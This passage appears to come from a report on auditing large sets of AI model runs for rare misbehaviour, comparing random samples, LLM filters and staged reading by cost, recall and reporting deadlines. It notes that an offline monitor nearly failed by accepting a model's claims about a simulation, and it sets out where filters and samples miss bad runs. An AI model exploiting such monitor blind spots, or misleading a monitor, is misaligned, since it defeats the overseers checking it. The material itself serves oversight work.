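If the reader recognises none of the bad runs, all three plans fail, however much is spent on that reader. A different model reading 1,000 random runs would then have a better chance of finding a bad one than the original reader would with all 100,000. Anthropic's offline monitor came close to failing this way when it accepted Mythos 5's claims about a simulation.

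### Choosing by aim

Investigators looking for any serious case should normally choose the filter, provided they have tested it on planted cases. The $186,000 they save would more than pay for a second reader, a better filter, and a sample of the runs the filter did not flag. Reading everything makes sense when nobody can name a trace that a bad run would leave, or when missing one would cost far more than the reading.

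If the company has to identify every victim, neither plan is adequate on its own. Even Plan C has a two-in-three chance of missing at least one of the five bad runs. After confirming a bad run, investigators would do better to read every other run of the same exercise or from the same test builder, because related runs are more likely to share the fault. If 3,000 runs shared the environment, reading them would cost $6,000.

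Plan A, the random sample, is the best of the three for estimating how common an ordinary behaviour is. If 5% of runs show the behaviour, Plan A gives an estimate within about 1.7 percentage points, once investigators have corrected for the reader's errors. Reading all 100,000 runs would eliminate this sampling error. But if the investigators knew only that the reader's recall was between 75% and 85%, that uncertainty could still move the estimate by about 0.3 points either way. They would improve the result more by measuring recall than by reading the other 99,000 runs. Plan A provides very little information about a behaviour that occurs in only five of the 100,000 runs. Even if the reader flagged nothing in the sample of 1,000, that result would be compatible with as many as 375 bad runs in total, after allowing for the reader's misses.

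A team that wants to explain a known incident doesn't need any of these sampling plans. It should spend its computing budget on reruns and its time reading the transcript.

### Spending in stages

Investigators don't have to choose one plan at the outset. They can begin cheaply and decide in advance which results would justify more spending. For the company's records, the stages might look like this, with Haiku as the filter:

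| Stage | Computing cost | Time to dismiss false alarms | Trigger for doing more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot on 1,000 random runs and 100 planted cases | $2,200 | 1.7 hours | If the filter misses more than 15 planted cases, rebuild it before going on |
| Filter everything and read the 2% it selects | $14,000 | 3.3 hours | If people confirm a bad run, read all related runs |
| Read 5,000 random runs that the filter passed over | $10,000 | 8 hours | If people confirm a bad run, read everything that remains |
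| Read the other 92,000 runs | $184,000 | 153 hours | |

The first three stages cost about $26,000. If there is a 20% chance of needing the last stage, the average cost is $63,000, compared with $200,000 for reading everything at once. Staging would save money on average unless the chance of needing the last stage was above 94%. In the worst case, the company would spend about $210,000, 5% more than reading everything from the start.

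The triggers differ in what they can detect. A filter with 90% recall would fail the test on planted cases by chance about 4% of the time. One with 80% recall would pass about 13% of the time, and one with 70% recall would almost never pass. But the test measures recall only on bad runs like the planted ones. The sample of 5,000 unflagged runs covers every kind of bad run, but it is much less sensitive. If the filter had missed all five bad runs, that sample and the reader together would have only a 19% chance of finding one. Investigators who can strengthen only one trigger should therefore plant more varied cases.

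The team should also decide in advance to stop and rewrite the definition if the first 30 flags take more than 20 minutes each on average, or if the reader flags more than 2% of runs. Otherwise the last stage could take the team four times as long as planned.

Staging suits the reporting rules, because a developer can file what it knows after the second stage and amend the report later. But it can take more calendar time. At 10 million tokens a minute, the filter takes a week and reading the remaining runs takes nearly another, so the whole sequence would barely fit within California's 15-day deadline. A team that has a deadline and expects to need the last stage may reasonably start with it.

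A fixed budget has other advantages. Investigators who are estimating prevalence should set the sample size beforehand, because stopping when the result looks convenient biases the estimate. A fixed budget also needs only one approval, whereas in a staged review someone has to release money for each stage. That is often the company under investigation, which may become less willing to pay as the findings get worse. METR's visit to OpenAI grew from two days to six because the company invited the team back. Anthropic has gone further and says it intends to give METR "as much time as it deems necessary". An agreement could be firmer if the company under investigation set aside the full $210,000 at the start and gave the investigators the right to begin each stage as soon as the results met its trigger.
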